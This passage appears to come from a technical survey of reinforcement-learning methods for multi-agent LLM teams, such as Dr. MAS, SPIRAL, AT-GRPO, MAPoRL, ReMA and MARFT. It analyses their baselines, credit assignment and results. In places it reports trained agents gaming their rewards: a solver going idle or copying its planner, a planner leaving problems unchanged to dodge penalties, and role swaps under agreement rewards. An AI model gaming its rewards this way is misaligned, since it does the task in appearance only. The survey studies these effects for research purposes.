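Feng and colleagues warn that an agent's gradient can grow without limit if the fraction does. But the fraction is bounded when the number of rollouts is fixed. In a group of $N$ rewards, none can be more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. A reward reaches this limit when all the others are equal, like the single failure in ten that gave −3. The fraction is an average of squared advantages, so it can't exceed $N-1$.

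For the search team, with five rollouts per question, the ceiling is 4, so the mismatch can at most double the typical length of a gradient. The ceiling is lower on mathematics, where each agent acts once or twice in every rollout. No rollout can count more than twice as much as another, so the fraction stays below 2. GRPO still produced clear spikes on mathematics.

The mismatch alone therefore can't produce a gradient norm of 80, but it could start a process that does. Oversized steps may make an agent's text erratic, which makes $z_k$ larger at the next step and damages the rollouts that its partners learn from. A verifier trained on the final reward would then earn more reward by calling the search agent less, much as the main agent in the introduction stopped calling its helper. This account is plausible, but the experiments don't track whether these steps occur in this order.

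### When an agent acts too rarely

A separate average is less reliable because it uses fewer rewards. In the worked example, the search agent's mean of 0.5 comes from two rollouts. Even if the agent's true success rate were 90%, the same as the group's, it would have one success and one failure 18% of the time. In that case, the group's average would be the better baseline, and Dr. MAS would be correcting a mismatch that arose by chance.

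If an agent acts only once in a group, its mean reward equals that single reward, so its advantage is zero. Its advantage is also zero whenever all the rollouts it acts in have the same outcome, even if other rollouts in the group have different outcomes. The table shows how often this happens when outcomes are independent.

| Rollouts in which the agent acts | True success rate 50% | True success rate 90% |
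|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 8 | 1% | 43% |

If the search agent acts in two rollouts and both fail, it gets no update. This can be reasonable, because the verifier may call the agent only when the team is already likely to fail. But both queries may also have been poor, in which case the agent learns nothing from them.

Counting each message separately overstates the evidence. Suppose the search agent writes three queries in a failed rollout and one in a successful rollout. Dr. MAS counts all four, so the successful query gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Four separate rollouts with one success would give the same advantages, but here there were only two outcomes.

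Dividing by a small deviation can also magnify trivial differences. The search experiments include a penalty of 0.01 for an invalid action. If the search agent acts in two successful rollouts and the penalty lowers one reward to 0.99, its advantages are almost +1 and −1, as large as for a success and a failure. Dr. MAS adds a small constant to the deviation, but this only helps when the deviation is close to that constant. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for a single agent. When the trainer divides by the deviation, the error in the update has a lower limit proportional to the reward's noise divided by the reward's variance, and this limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts. For an agent in Dr. MAS, only the rollouts it took part in count.

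Feng and colleagues don't break down their results by how often each agent acted. A trainer could use the group's statistics when an agent has too few rollouts of its own, but they don't test this either.

### Credit is still shared

With separate baselines, agents in the same rollout get different advantages because their rollouts succeed at different rates. This difference can be mistaken for individual credit, but it doesn't measure who was responsible for the outcome. In the worked example, suppose the answer agent acts in all ten rollouts. In the failed one, it gets −3 and the search agent gets −1. These values would be the same even if a bad query had caused the failure and the answer agent had made the best of poor evidence.

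Within a rollout, all of an agent's messages get the same advantage, so a redundant first query gets as much credit as the second query that found the answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit across agents and turns remains unsolved.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, a later study, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used per-agent normalization in all 36 of their team training settings. Wrong and unfinished answers still earned the full reward whenever the team's final answer was correct. The shared reward was only one obstacle. In a team where three agents answer and another combines their answers, scoring each of the three on its own answer still left them less accurate than the same model trained alone.

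*Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for individual tokens to Dr. MAS. An outside model extracts useful information, such as a correction, from the messages that follow a response. The trainer then calculates how likely each token of the response would have been if the agent had been given that information. Each token gets positive credit if the information makes it more likely and negative credit if it makes it less likely.

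With 4-billion-parameter solvers and verifiers, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.5% to 64.3%. Part of the gain may come from the outside model, which Dr. MAS doesn't use. Without a filter that checks whether each fact shifts the tokens in the direction the outcome supports, training did worse than with Dr. MAS alone.

### SPIRAL: role baselines when the other player is an opponent

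Separate baselines appeared earlier in competitive games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from MAGRPO's) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a trading game. In these *zero-sum* games, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. The aim was to improve the model's general reasoning, measured on eight mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

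Each game and role has its own baseline $b$, a running average that the trainer updates after every game:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

This average carries over from one game to the next, so it avoids Dr. MAS's problem with tiny samples. But it lags slightly behind the current policy and does not account for differences between individual games, such as which card a player holds.

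One player is often more likely to win, for example because it moves first. During training, the first player's share of wins rose from 43% to 62%. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, its average reward rose from about −0.15 to +0.25. With baselines of +0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second, a win has an advantage of +0.75 for the first player and +1.25 for the second.

Without role baselines, training broke down. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving little more than its move. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. The gradients spiked and then dropped to nearly zero. With role baselines, the gradients stayed stable and the model kept reasoning.

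This effect is surprisingly large. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards cancel, so a baseline shared by both roles would be about zero, the same as having none. At the final average reward of 0.25, a separate baseline for each role reduces the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.94. Either some games were much more lopsided than the average, or the collapse depended on more than the noise that role baselines remove.

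Liu and colleagues also compared a learning opponent with fixed ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the poker game alone and averaged its scores over the eight benchmarks.

| Training | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Against itself | 43.4 |

Of these, only self-play improved the model's reasoning. Against Gemini, the model won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, it won 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

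Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can exploit the particular weaknesses of a fixed opponent, but has to keep playing better to beat one that improves. The win rates alone don't prove this, since a model that wins 62.5% of its games can still learn plenty from its losses. They do show that self-play helps in another way, by giving the model an equally strong opponent, so that it both wins and loses from the start. A model that loses every game gets the same reward each time and learns nothing.

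*MARSHAL* (2025), another self-play project, found a similar pattern. In its experiments, a model trained on poker against a fixed opponent did much worse on other games than one trained by self-play. Removing agent-specific normalization also hurt performance.

An improving opponent can therefore help by keeping the game at a useful level of difficulty. But teammates' choices have to fit together, and a change in one agent can break coordination that was working. Players in a zero-sum game have no such coordination to lose, so SPIRAL's results don't show that faster-changing partners would help a cooperative team.

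## AT-GRPO: roles trained apart and roles trained together

If teammates' choices have to fit together, models that each learned a role alone may work badly once combined. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two agents separately, combining them, and comparing them with a pair trained together. Its training method is AT-GRPO, where "AT" stands for "agent" and "turn". ICLR accepted the paper for 2026 and also lists it as *Stronger Together*.

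### Why ordinary groups fail in a team

GRPO judges a response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. In a team, the prompt for the second turn includes the messages from the first. In Zhao and colleagues' coding team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test case. The system runs the program on the test case and shows both agents any mismatch, and they revise until the program passes or they reach four turns. Four rollouts of one problem start from the same prompt, but by the second turn their prompts contain different programs and tests.

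Suppose one rollout's program passes 80% of the reference tests after the first turn, and the coder's revision lowers this to 70%. In another rollout, the revision raises the pass rate from 10% to 50%. If the trainer compares each final score with the average of the two, 60%, the harmful revision gets a positive advantage and the helpful one a negative advantage. If it instead compares only responses with identical contexts, each group after the first turn usually holds a single response, so the model learns nothing from it.

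Zhao and colleagues write that the mixed average biases the advantages, but like other poorly matched baselines, it mostly makes them noisier.

### Comparing responses at every message

AT-GRPO builds a new group for every message. For each agent at each turn, the trainer does the following:

1. It samples $K$ responses from one context. The experiments use $K = 4$.
2. It scores each response immediately.
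3. It computes each advantage from the mean and standard deviation of those $K$ scores alone.
4. It adds the highest-scoring response to the conversation and moves on to the next agent or turn. All $K$ responses still count in the update.

Dr. MAS gives each agent its own average over a whole group of rollouts, while AT-GRPO compares only responses from the same agent in the same context. Continuing from a single response also reduces the number of responses to sample. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, the trainer samples $nHK$ responses, which is 32 for two agents, four turns and $K=4$. The full tree described in the section on CoLLM needs 680.

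### Team rewards and role rewards

Each response's reward adds a team score to a score for the agent's own role:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{role}}_{t,i}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. In the coding team, the team score is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's role score is mostly that same share. The tester's role score depends mostly on whether a known correct solution passes its test.

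The team and role scores influence training less evenly than the formula suggests. The trainer subtracts the mean reward of the $K$ responses, which cancels any part of the reward that is the same for all of them. The coder and the tester write at the same time, so the program's score on the reference tests doesn't depend on which test the tester writes. The tester therefore learns only from its role score, which favours correct tests whether or not they help the coder find a bug. In mathematics, the team score depends on whether the final answer is right, and every turn receives the same value. Only one of the four responses continues to the end, so this score can't distinguish it from the other three.

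Unlike MAGRPO, AT-GRPO therefore gives agents individual credit, but largely for doing a job as the designer defined it. A designer can also make an agent's score depend on what its partner does. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that either answers from it or abstains. The searcher is rewarded only if the evidence is sufficient and the generator chooses to answer. The generator is rewarded for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't. A searcher that finds sufficient evidence therefore gets nothing if the generator abstains, but otherwise neither agent loses reward for the other's mistake.

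When the searcher's reward did not depend on the generator, search improved quickly but the generator improved little at using the search results. With linked rewards, both improved. The full method averaged 47.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 45.6% for the best single-agent method.

### What immediate scores can miss

Scoring a message before anyone acts on it takes little compute, but a message that scores well can still cause problems later. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Pushing a box onto the nearest target raises the team score at once, even if that box then blocks another. The planner's role score partly corrects for this by rewarding moves that avoid common dead ends.

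Zhao and colleagues prove that continuing from the best-scoring response is optimal if a response with a higher immediate score never has a lower chance of eventual success than one with a lower score. That is a strong assumption, and the proof also needs equally scored responses to be equally valuable, which the assumption doesn't guarantee. If a response that can't lead to success ties with a promising one, the assumption can still hold, but the trainer may continue from the response that can't succeed.

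Choosing the best of four also changes what the agents practise on. If an agent writes a good first message 30% of the time, the best of four is good $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ of the time, provided the scores identify a good one. Its partner then trains mostly on good first messages but receives them only 30% of the time after training, so it adapts to a better partner than it will have and gets less practice at recovering from a bad start. In the experiments, each agent gave its most likely response during evaluation instead of sampling one, which may have narrowed the gap between training and evaluation.

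The detailed immediate scores seem to matter little on the planning and game tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a reward for solving the task and one for correct formatting, the 8-billion-parameter team fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on route planning, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. On these tasks an agent can submit a complete plan in one message, so its immediate score is often the final one. A long project in which early messages only prepare later work would be a harder test.

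### Results by model size

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the games and Plan-Path, which asks for a route across a 10-by-10 grid, one agent writes code to find a solution, and a planner checks the output and chooses the moves. In mathematics, one agent reasons in words and the other writes Python. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the smaller model first.

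| Benchmark | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 29.0 / 54.0 | 69.0 / 72.0 | 87.0 / 99.0 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 3.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 16.0 | 1.0 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 96.0 | 11.5 / 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 11.0 / 47.0 | 10.0 / 71.0 | 82.0 / 96.0 | 96.0 / 93.0 | 97.0 / 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.8 / 25.7 | 19.0 / 28.0 | 20.6 / 24.2 | 20.9 / 30.3 | 24.0 / 33.1 |
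| APPS | 17.0 / 37.0 | 16.6 / 44.4 | 17.6 / 40.2 | 17.6 / 45.8 | 18.6 / 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 3.0 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 17.6 | 4.8 / 10.3 | 4.8 / 18.1 | 7.8 / 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 18.3 | 13.3 / 36.6 | 13.3 / 33.3 | 16.7 / 50.0 | 13.3 / 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 / 26.7 | 13.0 / 30.0 | 16.7 / 26.7 | 16.7 / 35.2 | 18.3 / 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.8 / 54.8 | 35.9 / 56.5 | 35.0 / 53.2 | 39.6 / 56.8 | 35.2 / 56.6 |

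The new grouping matters most on Sokoban with the larger model, where ordinary GRPO reached 30% and AT-GRPO at least 96%. On Sudoku and Plan-Path, ordinary GRPO brought the larger model's team close to the maximum score. On all six coding and mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO left that team worse than before training, while AT-GRPO improved it, though sometimes by less than a point. The smaller model gained far less on Sokoban, so the method still needs a capable starting model.

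Comparing the trained teams with the single agent overstates the value of training together. On APPS, the larger single agent scored 37.0% after training, the untrained team 44.4%, and the best trained team 46.5%, so most of the gap between the trained team and the single agent existed before the team was trained. On the games, planning and mathematics tasks, the single agent also lacks the partner that writes and runs code, so the comparison does not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of having a tool.

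### Training agents apart and then joining them

A more direct test of co-adaptation comes from Plan-Path with the smaller model.

| Agents | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5.0 |
| Each agent trained and tested alone | 11.0 and 14.5 |
| The same two agents, joined after training | 16.0 |
| Two agents trained together | 96.0 |
| Two agents trained together, then given each other's roles | 6.0 |

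The untrained team solved 10%, so separate training added 6 percentage points and joint training added 86. In one Sokoban example, before joint training, the code-writing agent correctly worked out a path for the box, but the planner followed that path itself and walked into a wall. After joint training, the planner moved behind the box and pushed it along the path. An agent that trains alone never receives a path from another agent, so it cannot learn how to use one.

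But the comparison changes more than whether the partner learns. An agent trained alone also never sees the prompts it will get in the team, which contain another agent's code and output, though a fixed partner could supply these. As the algorithm is written, the trainer scores the code-writing agent before the planner acts, so much of the adaptation may be the planner learning to use its partner's output. If so, training the planner with a frozen partner might recover much of the gain, but Zhao and colleagues don't test this. Kimi K2.5, discussed in a later section, trains a coordinator with frozen partners at a much larger scale.

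Some of the gap may have nothing to do with coordination. Zhao and colleagues found that the jointly trained code-writing agent learned to write standard route-finding algorithms. Such a program can solve Plan-Path without a planner's help, yet neither agent exceeded 14.5% when trained alone. Some feature of the solo training, such as the feedback or the number of attempts, may have kept the code-writing agent from discovering the algorithm.

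When the two models swapped roles, performance fell almost to the level of one untrained agent, which shows that they had specialized. It doesn't show that they had adapted to each other in particular, because a model trained only to plan would probably write poor code for any partner.

### MAPoRL: rewards for influencing a discussion

*MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for training models together. In its method, MAPoRL, several models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns, each revising its answer after reading the others'. A verifier, a model trained to judge whether answers are correct, scores them. Each model then updates its own policy with PPO.

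A message's reward includes the verifier's scores for later answers as well as for its own answer. If a model's correct answer leads two others to abandon a wrong one, it gets credit for their improvement. Park and colleagues add incentives for correcting mistakes and persuading others. These rewards assign credit more finely than a single final score, but they aren't counterfactual, because a message gets the same reward even if the others would have corrected themselves anyway. The verifier's mistakes can also spread, since a model can get credit for persuading others to adopt an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts.

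Park and colleagues argue that training one model alone doesn't produce collaboration, using a game in which each model either collaborates or works independently. Suppose, with made-up rewards, that each model gets 10 if both collaborate, 4 if it works independently, and 0 if it collaborates alone. If a fixed partner collaborates 20% of the time, collaborating earns 2 on average, so the other model learns to work independently. If the partner collaborates 60% of the time, collaborating earns 6 and the model learns to do it, but collaboration still fails 40% of the time because the partner never improves. Training both would raise the average reward to 10.

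The game has the same structure as the Stag Hunt, so joint training can fail too. If both models start out collaborating 20% of the time, collaboration becomes rarer, because it earns an average reward of 2 while working independently earns 4. A bonus of 3 for collaborating raises its average reward to 5, and both models then learn to collaborate.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues list 65.0% for an untrained Phi-3-mini model and 81.0% for models trained with MAPoRL. The 16-point gain includes any improvement in the models' individual problem solving and any benefit that discussion brings without training. Park and colleagues did not train one language model by reinforcement learning beside a fixed partner in any of their experiments, so their claim about training one model alone rests mainly on the game. Zhao and colleagues' own team, in which one agent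 can run Python, scored 84.4% with the same model before any training and 88.7% after it, so here too the team's design made a larger difference than training.

### When training alone is enough

Not every kind of team shows the gap seen on Plan-Path. Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone, put copies of it in every role, and compared this team with a team trained jointly. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and coding.

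On mathematics with the largest model, a team in which a fourth agent combines the answers of three others scored 68.2% when trained jointly with separate weights, and 71.0% when it used copies of the model trained alone. When an orchestrator planned for three workers, copies of the model trained alone also matched or beat the jointly trained team.

Joint training came out ahead only when a generator revised its answers after an evaluator's verdict and the two roles had separate weights. It did so on mathematics at every model size and on coding at the two smaller sizes. The evaluator learned to send back answers cut off by the length limit, and the generator learned to finish them on the next turn. Part of the advantage came from having more room to write. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting a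 single agent write a longer response closed most of the gap.

These results fit the Plan-Path experiment if joint training helps mainly when an agent must learn to use a partner's messages. An agent that answers a mathematics problem independently needs little that it couldn't learn alone, but a Sokoban planner has to turn the box's path into its own moves. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once, so small differences between the designs may be due to chance.

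### Shared or separate weights

Separate weights let each role specialize, while shared weights let a role learn from the others' data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the task. In coding, where writing programs and writing tests are different jobs, separate weights scored higher on average, by 2.4 points with the smaller model and 1.2 with the larger one. In mathematics, where both agents reason about the same problem, shared weights were 2.1 points ahead with the smaller model, but separate weights were 3.9 points ahead with the larger one, so the task alone doesn't explain which works better. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on that benchmark by about 3 points.

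Zeng and colleagues found that separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, and they traced much of this to how much each role's text counts in training. The trainer averages the update over the tokens of each response, so a 100-token verdict counts as much as a 4,000-token solution, and each token of the verdict counts 40 times as much as a token of the solution. Under shared weights, a role that writes short messages can dominate the update while the roles that solve the problem learn slowly. After the roles were reweighted, shared weights learned as fast as separate ones and reached the same peak. Poor results from shared weights therefore do not always mean that the roles need different skills.

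Separate weights can be updated unevenly when several agents play the same role. In Zeng and colleagues' setup, a role with three agents took three optimizer steps for every one taken by a role with a single agent. The three-agent role's accuracy could then decline after its peak, and merging the three steps into one delayed the decline.

### Unfamiliar partners

All these experiments test agents with the same partners they were trained with. Park and colleagues report that MAPoRL's gains carry over to new kinds of problem, but they may not carry over to new partners. Two agents can settle on a private convention, such as always listing moves for the box and never for the player, that works well between them but confuses any other partner.

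This happens with agents that aren't language models. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents that won every game with their training partners could win none with new ones. In its own experiments, though, agents trained by independent PPO coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. Language models already share a language, which may make private conventions less likely, but a team reward doesn't encourage them to stay understandable to outsiders.

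*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests *ad hoc teamwork*, or cooperation without prior coordination, on language models that talk freely but have not been trained together. Researchers could test whether joint training makes a model better or worse at working with unfamiliar partners by training the Plan-Path pair twice from different random seeds, then combining the code-writing agent from one run with the planner from the other. Each model would keep its own role, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' swap. If the new pair still solved about 96% of problems, the agents would have learned their roles, while a large drop would mean they had adapted to their original partners.

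## ReMA: agents updated in turn, and agents that stop contributing

One remedy for non-stationarity is to train the agents in turn, so that each learns while its partners' weights stay fixed. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this schedule to train one language model to plan how to solve a problem and another to carry out the plan.

### A planner and a solver

The planner, which Wan and colleagues call the meta-thinking agent, reads a problem and writes instructions without giving the answer. The solver, or reasoning agent, reads the problem and the instructions and writes a full solution. One problem is to count the points with whole-number coordinates strictly inside a rectangle with corners at (±5, ±4). Without a plan, the model counted 99 points including the boundary, subtracted 40 for the boundary because it had counted the corners twice, and answered 59. The planner's instructions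 were to find the boundaries and count only the points inside them, which gives 9 × 7 = 63.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer without it. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the solutions the solver samples from its plan. A plan that states a final answer gets a penalty of −1.

Training repeats two phases:

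1. The planner stays fixed and writes plans. The solver samples solutions and updates its weights.
2. The solver stays fixed. The planner samples new plans, the solver attempts them, and the planner updates its weights.

In the mathematics experiments, the trainer first selects problems that the current pair of agents solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so that most groups of samples contain both successes and failures. Only one agent learns from each phase's rollouts.

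### Results, and where training was unstable

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and on two benchmarks where the model judges which of two answers is better. The third column is for a single model trained to write a plan before its solution.

| Model and task | Single model, untrained | Single model, trained | Single model, trained to plan first | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
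| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging | 60.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judging | 68.5 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

ReMA has the highest average in four of the five rows, but the margins are small. With Qwen on mathematics, all of its gain over the untrained model comes from two short contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It solved four more problems in each. Its average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly. None of these experiments trained the same pair of agents simultaneously, so they don't show whether taking turns helped.

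Wan and colleagues also built a version in which the planner and solver exchange messages over many turns, until the planner writes a marker that ends the conversation. To save time, they gave both roles the same weights and updated them together, so neither agent stayed fixed. Ordinary GRPO limits the change in each token's probability separately, but they averaged the changes over a whole turn and limited the average.

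With up to 30 turns of 512 tokens each, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average on the seven test benchmarks rose by about 5 points. Under some other limits on turns and length, training collapsed, and the model either repeated itself at great length within one turn or wrote empty responses after a few turns.

A small experiment on 133 training problems compared shared weights updated simultaneously with separate weights updated in turn, switching every ten steps. The shared weights learned noticeably faster. But each separate agent was updated in only half the steps and had no access to its partner's data, so the update schedule may not be the reason.

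### Measuring each agent's gain in order

Wan and colleagues justify updating the two agents in turn by treating them as two blocks of one model. If updating either block never lowers the team's expected return, the return can't fall over a full round. Kuba, Chen and colleagues had already worked out a version of this argument for any number of agents in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their version also lets all the agents learn from one batch of rollouts.

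Their starting point is the *multi-agent advantage decomposition*. Put the agents in any order, and let $Q(s, a_{1:m})$ be the expected return in state $s$ once the first $m$ agents have chosen their actions and the rest follow their current policies. The gain from agent $m$'s action is

$$A_m(s, a_{1:m}) = Q(s, a_{1:m}) - Q(s, a_{1:m-1}),$$

and the gains add up to the advantage of the joint action:

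$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_{1:m}).$$

The proof is that every intermediate $Q$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

In the earlier task, exactly one of two agents must answer. Each answers with probability 0.4, so the team succeeds with probability 0.48. If agent 1 answers, the probability of success rises to 0.60, a gain of 0.12. If agent 2 then stays silent, success is certain, a gain of 0.40. The two gains add up to 0.52, the advantage of a success over the average of 0.48.

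Kuba and colleagues update the agents in the same way, measuring each agent's gain under the new policies of those before it. Suppose agent 1 has moved to answering 80% of the time. After the trainer reweights the old rollouts for this change, as in the experience-replay example, agent 2's average gain is

- 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.24 for staying silent
- −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.36 for answering.

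Agent 2 therefore learns to answer less. If it stops answering, the team succeeds 80% of the time. When both agents moved at once to answering 80% of the time, success fell to 32%.

### When the expected return cannot fall

In longer tasks, a new policy also changes which states the team reaches, and gains measured under the old policies may be wrong there. Kuba and colleagues bound this error with a penalty. If the joint policy changes from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$, then

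$$J(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[L_m - C D_m\big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_m$ is agent $m$'s expected gain, given the updates already made by the agents before it. $D_m$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's old and new policies in the state where they differ most. An agent that keeps its policy unchanged contributes zero to the sum, so if each agent in turn chooses the policy that maximizes its own term, no term is negative and the expected return can't fall.

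The penalty is severe in long tasks. In a one-step task, $\gamma$ can be 0, so $C$ is 0 and the large steps in the example are safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, $C$ is 39,600, and an expected gain of 0.1 outweighs the penalty only if the divergence is below about 0.0000025. Trainers of language models often use no discount ($\gamma = 1$), which makes $C$ infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

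The proof also assumes that the advantages are known exactly for every state and joint action, and that the agents have separate weights. If the agents share weights, updating one also changes the agents updated before it.

Kuba and colleagues' two practical algorithms relax these conditions. Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) limits the average divergence instead of penalizing the largest one. Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO) uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set range but doesn't strictly bound the change. Both estimate advantages from samples, so an update can lower the return.

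On simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, both algorithms beat versions of PPO that share weights between agents. Those versions differ in weight sharing as well as update order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of update order. Even in theory, the exact procedure only approaches Nash equilibria, so in the climbing game it could still stop at the equilibrium with a reward of 7.

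### MARFT: the same idea for language models

Agents in a language-model team often write one after another, so each reads what the earlier ones have written. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a pass through the team as a sequence of decisions, made for example by a planner, then a solver, then a verifier. A centralized critic predicts the return from the messages so far, and each agent learns with clipped PPO. In a finer-grained version, the critic predicts the return at every token, so tokens from different agents can get different advantages.

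Liao and colleagues describe updating one agent's policy per training epoch and cycling through the team. This reduces non-stationarity, but in a team of four each agent learns in only one epoch out of four. Reusing a single batch for all agents, as HAPPO does, would avoid some of that limitation but bring back the problem of extreme weights on rollouts with long messages. Liao and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to clipped PPO trained on a finite number of samples.

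They tested teams of two to four agents, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for coding. The table averages the scores on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Agents | Untrained team | Independent PPO | MARFT, shared weights | MARFT, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |

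Both versions of MARFT beat independent PPO in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size, including those for coding. However, Liao and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Independent PPO also gives every agent its own critic, and the CoLLM experiments suggest that the choice of critic alone can make a large difference.

The results give little evidence that the order of updates is the cause. When agents share weights, none can stay fixed while another learns, yet the shared-weight version scored higher than the separate-weight version in 13 of the 24 settings and lower in 10. A direct test would keep MARFT's critic and compare updating the agents simultaneously with updating them in turn.

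### Why taking turns can leave an agent idle

Even if every update raises the team's return, one agent may end up doing all the work. Suppose a planner's messages already contain a complete solution that is right 70% of the time, and the solver copies the answer. While the planner stays fixed, adding a long summary to the copied answer doesn't change the solver's average reward, so training doesn't push it to do more. While the solver stays fixed, the planner learns to solve more problems by itself. The return never falls, but the solver may never learn to correct the planner's wrong answers.

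An agent can earn more reward by doing nothing when acting risks a small penalty. In one ReMA experiment, the planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or leave it unchanged. A planner with 1 billion parameters quickly settled on leaving every problem unchanged, to avoid formatting penalties according to Wan and colleagues. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to choose based on the problem's difficulty. Leaving problems unchanged may have been sensible for the smaller model, since a bad plan can be worse than having no plan.

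The agents can also switch roles. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner for making the solver's answers agree with one another, correct or not, the planner began writing out solutions, often including the answer. The solver began checking these solutions, and a stock phrase about going through the solution to ensure correctness became 30 times as common.

The advantage decomposition doesn't determine who deserves credit either, because an agent's gain depends on the order in which the agents are counted. When agent 1 answers and agent 2 stays silent, the earlier calculation, which counted agent 1 first, gives 0.12 to agent 1 and 0.40 to agent 2. If agent 2 is counted first, its silence lowers the chance of success from 48% to 40%, so it gets −0.08 and agent 1 gets 0.60. Both orders are valid for planning updates, but agent 2's contribution is positive in one and negative in the other.

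### A solver that went quiet

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the solver in multi-turn ReMA often returned blank messages, or summarized or copied what the planner had written, and the planner did almost all the reasoning. Because the two roles share weights and are updated together in this version, the finding is not evidence that updating agents in turn causes idleness.

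To measure a message's influence, they blocked the model's attention to that message in every layer and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. A small difference means the message had little effect. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 steps, the team's reward collapsed to zero.

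Telling the agents not to give trivial responses narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy on MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.6%. The untrained model scored 75.0%. MATH500 has 500 problems, so these differences amount to three to six problems.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a detail of ReMA's loss. To stop long conversations from dominating an update, the trainer divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the rollout, $T$. If $Z_t$ is the gradient from turn $t$ before this division, the turn contributes

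$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

If two successful rollouts begin identically but one has two turns and the other has six, a turn with the same size of $Z_t$ in both has three times the effect in the shorter rollout. Zhang and colleagues prove that the effect is larger in the shorter rollout whenever $Z_t$ in the longer one is less than $T_{\text{long}}/T_{\text{short}}$ times its size in the shorter one. They also found that early in training, rollouts with an idle agent had fewer turns. They argue that training therefore reinforces idleness more strongly than collaboration.

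The theorem supports only part of this account. Zhang and colleagues' inequality implies that when both rollouts fail, the shorter one gets a larger penalty, although they write that it gets a smaller one. If short and long rollouts succeed equally often, the average advantage of each is zero and remains zero after division by $T$.

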